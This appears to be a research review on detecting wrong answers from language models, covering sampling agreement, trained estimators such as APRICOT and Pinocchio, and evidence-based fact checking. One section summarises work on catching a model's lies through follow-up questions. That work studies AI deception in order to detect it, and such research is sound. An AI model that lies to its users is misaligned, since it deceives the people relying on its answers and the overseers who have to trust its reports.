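A second model can improve error detection even when it is weaker than the first, as Xue and colleagues found when they used Llama-2-13B to check Llama-3-70B. Performance was best at an intermediate number of checks and fell when Llama-2-13B checked more answers. When the verifier was stronger than the model it checked, performance kept improving with more checks.

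If a system accepts only stable answers from the invented model described earlier, it answers 68 percent of questions, and 12 percent of those answers are wrong. The table shows how shared errors and false alarms affect the results when the system also requires a second model to agree.

| Second model | False answers it repeats | True answers it contradicts | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
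| Strong, with different errors | 20% | 10% | 56% | 3% |
| Weak, with different errors | 20% | 50% | 32% | 5% |
| Strong, with similar errors | 60% | 10% | 59% | 8% |
| Weak, with similar errors | 50% | 50% | 34% | 12% |

A weak second model whose errors differ from the first model's gives a lower error rate than a strong one with similar errors, but the system answers far fewer questions. A weak model with similar errors is useless because it removes true and false answers at the same rate. A user needs graded answers from both models to find out which case applies.

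### Why discussion can make a wrong answer look certain

A system can let the models debate and then measure how much they agree, instead of comparing separate answers. Wang and Zhang list three methods in which several agents interact, and they rate two of these as needing a lot of computation.

Debate should help if a model changes its answer because of a good argument. A model that answers magnesium could point out that magnesium is less dense than aluminum, and the others might correct their answers. But a model may also change its answer just because most of the others disagree. If four models answer aluminum and one answers magnesium, the fifth may switch to aluminum. The share answering aluminum then rises from 0.8 to 1, and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0, even though no model has given any evidence about the metals.

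Suppose five models answer independently, each is right 60 percent of the time, and those that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer. All five will be wrong on 1 percent of questions (0.4 to the fifth power), and a majority will be wrong on 32 percent. If debate leads every model to adopt the majority's answer, accuracy rises from 60 to 68 percent, but the share of questions on which all five agree on a wrong answer rises from 1 to 32 percent. Because the models now agree on every question, their level of agreement no longer helps identify errors. Correlated errors would make wrong majorities even more common.

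This is an extreme case, and the calculation doesn't show how often real models behave this way. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, copies of a single model agreed on a wrong answer to only five of 50 questions the model couldn't answer. Goel and colleagues leave the effect of model similarity on debate for future work. A simple precaution is to record each model's answer before the debate begins and calculate the uncertainty from those answers, even if the user sees the answer reached by debate.

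## Can a model trained on past mistakes predict new ones?

Sampling shows how often a model gives an answer, but not how often answers of that kind are true. An estimator trained on graded answers can learn the second rate, because the grades show which kinds of answer to which kinds of question were wrong.

The invented model from earlier gives stable true answers to 60 percent of questions and stable false answers to 8 percent. Agreement gives all these answers the same score. Suppose that, of the 68 stable answers per 100 questions, ten are to questions with a superlative, such as "lightest" or "oldest", and five of those ten are false. An estimator that had learned this pattern would give the ten a score of 0.5 and the other 58 a score of 55/58, or 0.95. Withholding the ten lowers the error rate from 12 to 5 percent, but it also removes five correct answers. To keep those five, the estimator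 has to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same kind of question.

### APRICOT

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, introduced a method called APRICOT. They had the target model answer about 12,000 questions from a dataset and graded the answers. They then used embeddings to group questions on similar topics, and trained a small language model to predict the target's accuracy on each group. For question *i* in group *C*(*i*), training minimizes

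$$\left(\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j \in C(i)} \mathbf{1}[a_j \text{ is correct}]\right)^2$$

where *p̂*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted confidence and *a*<sub>j</sub> is the target's answer to question *j*. One group, for example, contained three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint or part of one. If the target got two of them right, the estimator would learn to predict 0.67 for all three, including the one the target got wrong.

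Once trained, APRICOT needs only text from the target and no extra calls. The table gives its AUROC with and without the target's answer.

| Target and dataset | Stated confidence | APRICOT, question only | APRICOT, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

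Even without seeing the answer, the estimator beat the target model's stated confidence every time, because it had learned which questions the target tends to get wrong. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, showing the estimator the answer as well made almost no difference. An estimator that gains so little from the answer would give "aluminum" and "magnesium" about the same score on the question about structural metals.

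### Follow-up questions

Another approach trains the estimator on the target's replies to further questions. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used 48 fixed yes/no questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie. Some were about lying and some were about unrelated facts, while others had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They put each question to a separate copy of the conversation and fed the replies into a logistic regression:

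$$P(\text{lie}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{48} w_j z_j\Big)$$

where *z*<sub>j</sub> records the reply to question *j*, and training on known lies and truths sets the weights *w*<sub>j</sub> and the constant *b*. Text is enough, although log probabilities improve the results, and the user must be able to return the conversation to an earlier point.

The detector was trained on GPT-3.5 and separated that model's lies from its truths almost perfectly on new questions. But Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model otherwise answers the question correctly. When they replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It would probably do the same for a model that has mistakenly learned that aluminum is the lightest metal.

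*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) describes QueRE, a similar linear predictor trained on whether answers were correct. It uses the probability of a "yes" reply to each of about 50 questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?"

On Natural Questions, QueRE had an AUROC of about 0.95 for three Llama 3 models but only 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy did better on the two GPT models, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.69 respectively. The Llama results show that replies to follow-up questions can be very useful for predicting errors, but the GPT results are more relevant to users of commercial models.

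QueRE also needs token probabilities or an estimate of them. Estimating each "yes" probability from ten samples would take about 500 calls per answer. Sam and colleagues found that sampling lowered AUROC by less than two points, but they tested this with GPT-3.5 on a dataset where QueRE only reached 0.59. Chance is 0.5, so AUROC had little room to fall.

### Pinocchio

Kapoor and colleagues found that training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat untrained methods, and that a capable model could learn to judge other models' answers. Their method trains a model with open weights. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to closed models, using a single estimator for many target models.

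Hayes and colleagues collected 32,419 graded responses to questions from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which include images. The responses came from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. Because strong models make few mistakes on easy benchmarks, the researchers favoured benchmarks where these models get 20 to 80 percent of the questions right. They put all responses to the same question in the same set, training or test, so that the estimator could not learn the answer to a test question from another model's response.

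The estimator is an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they fine-tuned to read a question and a response and choose between two tokens, "i" for incorrect and "ii" for correct. If the logits of these tokens are *z*<sub>i</sub> and *z*<sub>ii</sub>, the score is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\exp(z_{ii})}{\exp(z_i) + \exp(z_{ii})}$$

The method uses the estimator's logits, so it doesn't need access to the target's. Scoring takes one pass through the estimator and about a tenth of a second, with no further calls to the target.

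The table compares Pinocchio with other methods on 1,953 held-out responses.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |
| Jev, a commercial decision model (text questions only) | 0.666 | 0.133 |
| Stated confidence combined with response length | 0.649 | 0.021 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.644 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Response length | 0.566 | 0.028 |
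| GPT-5-mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 | 0.110 |
| Semantic entropy of another model's samples (text questions only) | 0.467 | 0.266 |
| Agreement with another model's samples (text questions only) | 0.466 | 0.266 |

Pinocchio ranks answers far better than the alternatives, although recalibrated stated confidence has a lower calibration error. The breakdown by target model covers only the three weakest of the seven, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. On held-out responses from the four stronger models, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.856.

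The two sampling scores don't test sampling well, because Hayes and colleagues drew the samples from Qwen3-VL-8B instead of the model that wrote the answer. They therefore ran a second comparison with samples from the answering model.

### Sampling on hard questions

In the second comparison, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from each of seven text benchmarks, with ten samples per question. The other methods tested were agreement between samples, three graph measures from Lin and colleagues, SPUQ, and LofreeCP, which also works without token probabilities. In the table, "best other method" is the one with the highest AUROC in that row.

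| Benchmark | Correct answers out of 100 | Semantic entropy | Best other method | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 53 | 0.404 | 0.682 | 0.951 |
| ChemBench | 43 | 0.493 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| GPQA | 29 | 0.516 | 0.556 | 0.598 |
| HLE | 14 | 0.532 | 0.630 | 0.869 |
| OmniMath | 6 | 0.582 | 0.876 | 0.783 |
| BBEH | 3 | 0.352 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| SimpleQA | 2 | 0.441 | 0.827 | 0.791 |
| All questions together | 21 | 0.476 | 0.574 | 0.811 |

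Over all the questions, the sampling methods stayed near chance, and semantic entropy scored 0.477 even with 40 samples instead of ten. The same program scored 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result. Many of the hard questions have long answers, which an entailment model trained on short sentences may group badly.

Pinocchio's lead is large on LiveBench and HLE but almost disappears on ChemBench and GPQA. The results on the last three benchmarks are unreliable because Llama gave so few correct answers.

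### How much comes from recognizing the benchmark?

Pooling the questions favours an estimator that can tell easy benchmarks from hard ones. Based on the accuracies in the table, a scorer that ignores the answer and gives each response Llama's average accuracy on the benchmark the question came from would have an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's.

This scorer has an unfair advantage because it uses Llama's accuracy on the test, which Pinocchio does not have. But Pinocchio's training responses came from the same benchmarks, so it could learn which benchmarks are hard. Averaging the seven separate AUROC values instead gives 0.75 for Pinocchio, 0.63 for LofreeCP and 0.47 for semantic entropy. This reduces Pinocchio's lead over LofreeCP from 0.24 to 0.11.

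On the main test, the same calculation gives about 0.75 for a scorer that uses only the average accuracy on each benchmark. That would beat every alternative Hayes and colleagues tested there, but it is well below Pinocchio's 0.863, so Pinocchio must also be using other information.

The paper's best evidence for this comes from 397 questions that some of the seven models answered correctly and others did not. An estimator that used only the question would give every response to it the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Pinocchio reached 0.726 when comparing responses to the same question. To check that it was not just favouring the better models, the researchers also gave it answers labelled with the wrong model's name, and it still reached 0.705.

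This kind of comparison could expose the aluminum error, because the estimator has to rank "magnesium" above "aluminum" for the same question. But the test leaves out questions that all seven models got wrong, including any on which they share a misconception.

### Benchmark labels and new models

In the main test, Pinocchio's prompt also named the benchmark and the target model. Without those labels, its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name appears to matter more. A customer's question doesn't come with a benchmark name, so 0.813 is the more realistic figure for ordinary use.

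Hayes and colleagues also tested Pinocchio on thirteen models that had contributed no training data. The AUROC averaged 0.814 and ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 on 380 responses from GPT-6 Astra, which was released after they had trained the estimator.

The transfer depended on including weaker models in the training data. With responses from only the four strongest models, the average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and also adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. More varied mistakes probably helped, but the larger training sets could also explain part of the gain.

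Pinocchio also worked on benchmarks excluded from training, with an average AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.877 on those included. However, similar benchmarks remained in the training set, which weakens this evidence. For example, when Hayes and colleagues excluded MathVista and MathVision, they still included MathVerse and OmniMath. They report that excluding a whole domain lowers AUROC more than excluding a model does.

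The scores transferred less well as probabilities. On four unseen open models, the calibration error was 0.259. It fell to 0.076 after Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to about 100 graded answers from the new model and replaces each score *s* with

$$q = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, lowered the error to 0.058. A user who relies on a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, therefore needs to grade some answers first. But Platt scaling with a positive *a* never changes the order of the scores, so if "aluminum" scored higher than a correct answer before recalibration, it still will afterwards.

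### When the grades are wrong

An estimator learns any mistakes in the grades it is trained on. Ulmer and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included the reference answer word for word. Under that rule, if the reference answer were "magnesium", the false answer "Aluminum is lighter than magnesium" would count as correct. An estimator trained on these grades could learn to assign high confidence to similar false answers, and a test graded by the same rule would count that confidence as justified.

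For Pinocchio, Hayes and colleagues graded 15 benchmarks by matching answers and used GPT-5-mini to grade the other five against rubrics. An audit found problems in 18 of 12,972 grades. At that rate, grading mistakes would hardly affect the averages, but they could matter more for repeated errors if the answer key or the grader had the same misconception as the target.

### Does any of this isolate repeated errors?

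None of these experiments measures how well a trained black-box estimator detects repeated errors. Tan and colleagues came closest by training a probe on repeated errors, but the probe reads the target model's internal states.

Pinocchio's benefit in detecting repeated errors has to be inferred. Its score doesn't depend on agreement between samples, so a false answer doesn't score better for appearing in every sample. Hayes and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy fell below chance on LiveBench partly because Llama kept repeating the same wrong reasoning. Pinocchio reached 0.951 on those questions, so it may have caught many repeated errors. But bad grouping of long answers could also have lowered semantic entropy's performance, and they did not separate the two causes. They could test repeated errors separately using the ten samples they already have per question. Without that test,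 a good average could hide poor results on these errors.

There is also some reason to doubt that Pinocchio checks facts. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.861 on text questions, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter model on its own test. Such a small model probably stores far fewer facts than its targets, so it must rely largely on patterns in the questions and answers.

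SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, so it is the benchmark most like the question about metals. In the main test, Pinocchio scored only one of about 95 wrong SimpleQA answers above 0.9. But it scored nine of about 25 correct answers below 0.1, so withholding answers with scores that low would have removed more than a third of the correct ones.

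## What does checking against outside evidence add?

An evidence check compares a claim with something outside the models, such as a document, a calculation or the result of running a program. It asks whether the evidence supports the claim, however much or little the target model's answers vary. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, write the score as

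$$p = D(y, \mathcal{E})$$

where *y* is the claim, ℰ is the evidence and *D* estimates the probability that the claim is false. The formula doesn't include the target's other samples. "Aluminum" therefore gets the same score whether the model gives that answer once in ten samples or every time, and a repeated error has no built-in advantage. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise calls comparison with external evidence the most direct way to detect errors that come from wrong knowledge.

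A repeated error can still have an indirect advantage. If the model learned it from web pages, a search may find the same pages.

### From an answer to a verdict

Most checkers split an answer into claims, search for relevant passages, judge each claim against them and combine the verdicts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed an influential early version for biographies. They split the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For each fact, their program retrieved five passages from the person's Wikipedia article and asked a language model whether the fact was true or false. If *A* is the set of facts in answer *y*, and *C* is the source, the score is

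$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

SAFE (2024) extended this approach to the open web. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), SAFE also splits an answer into facts, but it sends a series of queries to Google and checks each fact against the returned snippets.

A score that averages over facts can be high even when the most important fact is wrong. Suppose a model is asked for the lightest widely used structural metal. It answers that this is aluminum, and adds that aluminum has a density of about 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, resists corrosion and conducts electricity. The response scores 0.75 because the three added claims are true, although its answer to the question is false.

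*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found that models also have more trouble with such claims. The researchers collected 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models tested judged those claims less accurately than the supplementary ones. Sonnet 5, for example, was right on 67 percent of the direct claims and 77 percent of the others.

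### Comparisons with sampling on the same answers

Min and colleagues tested both approaches on the same facts, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the judge. The table shows the F1 score for finding unsupported facts. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that are unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the method flags.

| Method | InstructGPT's facts | ChatGPT's facts |
|---|---|---|
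| Judge without evidence | 61.2 | 52.2 |
| Judge with other samples from the target | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Judge with Wikipedia passages | 78.7 | 61.9 |
| Flag every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 |

Checking against outside evidence clearly helped, while sampling did worse than flagging everything. But the search was easy because the program was told which Wikipedia article to read.

Su and colleagues used a more realistic search, in which the checkers had to find their own evidence in a copy of Wikipedia by keyword. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered 500 questions from each of six question sets. A larger Qwen model graded the answers against references, and human annotators agreed with at least 97 percent of its grades. The results are AUROC values, averaged here over the six sets.

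| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Entropy from token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Language model with retrieved passages | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Trained BERT classifier with retrieved passages | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Evidence first, token entropy if the evidence is insufficient | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The evidence checks did not consistently outperform the other methods, mainly because the search often failed. In one case, the target model credited the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.* to the wrong composers. The judge accepted this answer when it had no relevant passage, but rejected it when given a passage naming Barry De Vorzon.

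The two approaches make different mistakes. When one method was wrong about an answer, a method of the other kind was right 63 percent of the time on average, compared with about 50 percent for another method of the same kind. This explains why the combination in the last row did well.

But that combination offers little protection against a repeated error when the search fails, because it then relies on the target model's own certainty. Su and colleagues also tried averaging the two scores. If the model's certainty gives aluminum an error probability of 0 and the evidence gives it 1, the average is 0.5, the same as for an answer that both methods score at 0.5. They don't report results for repeated errors separately, so the size of the gain on those errors is unknown.

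### Harder claims and stronger checkers

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested checkers on 621 claims from long research reports. All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

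By the paper's counts, about 59 percent of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done as well as SAFE or FIRE. These two work from search snippets, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the report for context, summarizes the documents it finds and runs follow-up queries on each one. It searches again if the evidence is insufficient.

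The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised the test labels after reading its verdicts and reasons. The experts' accuracy on hidden claims with known answers rose from only 60.8 percent when they worked alone to 90.9 percent after three rounds of reviewing the checkers' arguments. On a separate benchmark, Factcheck-Bench, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 82.0 percent of the existing labels.

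Niwa and colleagues tested how much performance depends on finding the evidence and how much on reading it. Each model labeled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Evidence | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444–0.490 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691–0.752 |
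| A long extract from the same page | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569–0.670 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458–0.624 |

Every model did better when given the deciding passage, but some open models lost most of that gain when they had to find the passage among several pages. In a live search, the passage may not be among the results. Even when given the passage, the best models were far from perfect.

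### Two searches for the lightest metal

Whether a checker finds the article that Tan and colleagues cite, which calls aluminum the lightest structural metal, depends partly on the query.

If the query is "aluminum lightest structural metal", the search engine will favour pages that contain those words, including the article. An entailment model would then compare two nearly identical sentences and correctly classify one as implying the other, so the system would label the false claim as supported.

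Including the answer in the query improved the language-model judge's AUROC in nine of Su and colleagues' 12 comparisons, because it helps find passages about the claim. But if the answer is a common misconception, including it also helps find pages that repeat the misconception.

A query that leaves out the answer, such as "densities of structural metals", is more likely to find a table like this one.

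| Metal | Approximate density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|
| Magnesium | 1.74 |
| Aluminum | 2.70 |
| Titanium | 4.5 |
| Steel | 7.8 |

The table refutes the claim, but the judge has to compare the rows to see this. A checker that looks for a matching sentence may find neither support nor contradiction, and would do the same for the correct answer, "magnesium". A full table of densities would also include lithium, which is lighter than magnesium but too soft for structures, so the judge also needs evidence about which metals count as structural.

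If the search returns both the article and the table, the checker has to decide which to trust. FActScore avoids this problem by assuming that its source doesn't contradict itself, which is more reasonable for Wikipedia than for the open web. Counting the pages that support each answer is risky because five blogs that copied one article are only one piece of evidence. Niwa and colleagues instead used a list of approved sites that included government, university, news and company sites but not blogs. A similar list could exclude a blog that calls aluminum the lightest metal, but it might let through the same mistake on a manufacturer's website.

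### When the judge has learned the same error

A judge may also rely on what it learned in training when the evidence contradicts it. In an example from Min and colleagues, the check against samples and a judge with retrieved passages both accepted the false claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", although Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute this to a strong association between his name and Nigerian nationality.

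*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a related problem with summaries. When a summary correctly named an asteroid that the source text left unnamed, the judge could miss that the text didn't support the name. The paper's tests suggest that the judge misses such details because they match its own knowledge. A judge that has learned that aluminum is lightest could make the same mistake with a page that only calls aluminum light.

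Some checkers don't always search. *FIRE* (2024) describes a checker that either gives a verdict or searches again, depending on how confident the judge is. With GPT-4o as the judge, search raised the F1 score for false claims from 0.57 to 0.68 on one dataset but lowered it slightly on two others. GPT-4o apparently already had much of the information that the searches could have provided. But if the judge confidently makes the same error as the target, the checker may never run the search that could correct it.

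The rest of the answer can also mislead a judge. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4 the deciding passage for each claim, and it labeled 54 percent of the claims as supported. When they added the original question and the full answer, that share rose to 93 percent. The shares for the two commercial models changed much less.

Judges also wrongly label claims as unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a human audit of VeriScore, a checker similar to SAFE. Where annotators reached a consensus, they confirmed 97 percent of its "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones. An "unsupported" verdict is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false.

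### Claims that no source settles

In Niwa and colleagues' data, 29 percent of the claims had too little evidence for a verdict, although human annotators had candidate pages for almost all of them. The answers to 46 percent of the questions could also change over time, for example with a new company policy, so an old page may support a claim that is no longer true. Niwa and colleagues fixed a date for each label and gave it to the models, but this made a significant difference for only three of the six.

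The earlier hypothetical model shows why unsettled claims matter. It gives stable true answers to 60 percent of questions and stable false answers to 8 percent. Suppose evidence settles 70 percent of each kind of answer and the judge reads it correctly 90 percent of the time. In the second case below, the sources contain the same error for a quarter of the false answers they appear to settle.

| Sources | Answers the system gives | Coverage | Error rate |
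|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Supported only | 38% | 1.5% |
| Accurate | Supported and unsettled | 59% | 5.0% |
| Some repeat the error | Supported only | 39% | 4.3% |
| Some repeat the error | Supported and unsettled | 60% | 6.8% |

Every row is below the 12 percent error rate without an evidence check, but misleading sources nearly triple the lowest rate.

### What a search costs

Simple checks can be very cheap. In *FIRE*'s comparison, checking 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini cost $3.36 with SAFE and $0.34 with FIRE, mostly because FIRE's search costs were lower. But checking can cost far more than writing. *VEX-Bench* (2026) used a search agent to check articles containing misinformation. An article by GPT-5.4 cost about 1.2 cents to write and 17 cents to check, and web searches accounted for most of the difference. Human checking is even more expensive, and cost about $7.50 per claim in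 Niwa and colleagues' study.

Checking against outside evidence can also be slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore spent an average of 21 seconds on retrieval and 83 seconds on extracting and judging claims. Merging the extraction and judging steps and searching less often reduced retrieval to 13.5 seconds and extraction and judging to 9.5 seconds.

Searching only when the target's samples disagree would save money but, as with a second model, would leave repeated errors unchecked.

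### Tests, calculations and proofs

For some claims, a program can replace both the search and the judge. For example, dividing 3691 by 7 and by 13 leaves remainders of 2 and 12, which refutes one of GPT-3.5's reasons for denying that the number is prime. To prove that 3691 is prime, a program only has to divide it by the 17 primes up to 59, because the square of the next prime, 61, is greater than 3691.

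Tests run code and compare its output with the expected result. Suppose a model always writes a leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by four. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but a test for 1900 exposes the error, since 1900 was not a leap year. If the model also writes the tests, its test for 1900 may contain the same error, in which case the code will pass.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the stated assumptions, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended. If the assumptions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a number to be both even and odd, a valid proof can reach any conclusion.

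| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs and the formula are right |
| Code tests | The code gives the expected output for the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are right |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions | Whether the statement matches the question and its assumptions hold |

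Exact checks can also miss many correct claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested how well a fixed program and Claude Opus 5.5 could judge whether numbers in papers written by AI agents were traceable to recorded entries. Opus accepted 102 claims, including 91 that were traceable, which was 97 percent of all traceable claims. When the program also had to agree, only 52 claims were accepted. All but one were traceable, but those 51 were only 54 percent of all traceable claims. A traceable number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

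In the magnesium example, a program or a proof assistant can verify that 1.74 is less than 2.70, but establishing that these are the densities of magnesium and aluminum requires a measurement or a source that reports one.

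## How should a detector be tested and an abstention threshold be set?

A detector's AUROC depends on the mix of errors in the test. Tan and colleagues scored semantic entropy separately on varying and repeated errors. With those scores, its overall AUROC would be 0.86 for a model that repeats 5 percent of its errors, like the smallest Llama model they studied, and 0.75 for one that repeats 32 percent, like the largest. The detector would look worse on the second model only because more of that model's errors are repeated.

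Two detectors with the same AUROC can also miss different errors. Suppose the invented model from earlier answers 1,000 questions, giving 600 stable true answers, 80 stable false ones and 320 that vary, half of them wrong. Detector A accepts every unanimous answer. Detector B, which could be a check against a second model, also accepts 600 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, but the wrong answers it accepts are different.

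| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 760 | 600 | 600 |
| Varying errors accepted, out of 160 | 0 | 70 |
| Repeated errors accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| AUROC on all errors | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AUROC on varying errors | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| AUROC on repeated errors | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Only the separate results show that an agreement check is worth adding to B but would change nothing for A. If the system accepts only unanimous answers that B approves, ten errors remain. Assuming B approves stable and varying correct answers at the same rate, about 474 correct answers also remain, so the error rate falls to 2 percent and coverage to 48 percent.

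### A test that separates the two kinds of error

A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Generate the answer that a user would see and grade it against a reference.
2. Draw a set of samples to sort the questions by whether the answer repeats or varies. Sort the correct answers as well as the wrong ones, and state the number of samples, the temperature and the rule for deciding that two answers match.
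3. Draw new samples for the detector. With the same samples, an agreement score would automatically give every repeated error the best possible score.
4. Compute one AUROC for repeated errors against unanimous correct answers and another for varying errors.
5. Choose a threshold on other questions, then report coverage, the error rate among accepted answers and how many of those errors are repeated.

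Tan and colleagues came close to this by reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of error. But they apparently did not require the correct answers in the comparison to be unanimous, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Detector A, for example, has an AUROC below 0.5 on repeated errors only because some of the correct answers vary. Against only the 600 unanimous correct answers, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, as it should be, because A has no information about which unanimous answers are true.

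The mismatch can also make a good detector score poorly. Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to unanimous correct answers, 0.7 to repeated errors and 0.5 to correct answers that vary. It perfectly separates repeated errors like "iron" from unanimous correct answers like "aluminum", but its AUROC against all the correct answers is only 0.79. Hamidieh and colleagues avoided this problem in one analysis by comparing right and wrong answers with similar levels of agreement.

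The test needs many questions because only a small share of answers are repeated errors. With 500 questions, the invented model would make about 40 repeated errors. If a detector caught 20 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 34 to 66 percent.

### Mistakes in the grades

The choice of grader can change which detector seems best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading answers, on four datasets and four models. As a check, four people graded each of 450 answers.

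Random grading mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any method. If right and wrong answers are equally common and a grader reverses 5 percent of its grades at random, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.68. Mistakes that correlate with a detector's score are more serious because they can change how the methods rank.

Answer length is the clearest example. Many graders measure how many words an answer shares with the reference. "Magnesium is the lightest of the widely used structural metals" has ten words, and one of them matches the reference answer, "magnesium". Its precision is 0.1 and its recall is 1, so

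$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

With a threshold of 0.5, which many papers use, the grader marks this correct answer wrong. The product of token probabilities also tends to be low for long answers, so a detector that uses it gets credit for finding an error that doesn't exist.

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone was a competitive detector under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when a language model did the grading. The researchers recommend language-model graders, which also agreed best with human graders, but advise checking their grades against human ones on each new task. They also warn that if the same model grades answers and forms part of the detector, its mistakes can inflate the detector's score.

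Even a few grading mistakes can distort the results on repeated errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 2 percent of the 600 stable true answers in the example, the group of 80 repeated errors gains 12 correct answers. A perfect detector would then have an AUROC of about 0.93 on that group. The group is small enough for someone to check every answer by hand.

### What five samples did for an on-device model

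Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent on factual questions and had an AUROC of 0.47. A classifier that used 15 visible features of an answer, such as length and hedging words, did little better, with an AUROC of 0.55.

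They then drew five samples per question and withheld the answer when the samples disagreed by more than a threshold tuned on other questions. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages they report for 103 factual questions.

| | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 103 | 29 |
| Correct answers | 44 | 24 |
| Confident false answers | 59 | 5 |
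| False answers as a share of all questions | 57.3% | 4.9% |
| False answers as a share of answered questions | 57.3% | 17.2% |

This is about as strong a case for sampling as one could expect. Five samples were enough to remove 54 of the 59 false answers when there was almost no other usable warning. But the system also lost 20 of the 44 correct answers, left 72 percent of the questions unanswered and needed five times as much generation, which takes time and battery power on a phone. About one in six of the 29 remaining answers was still wrong, and with so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 36 percent.

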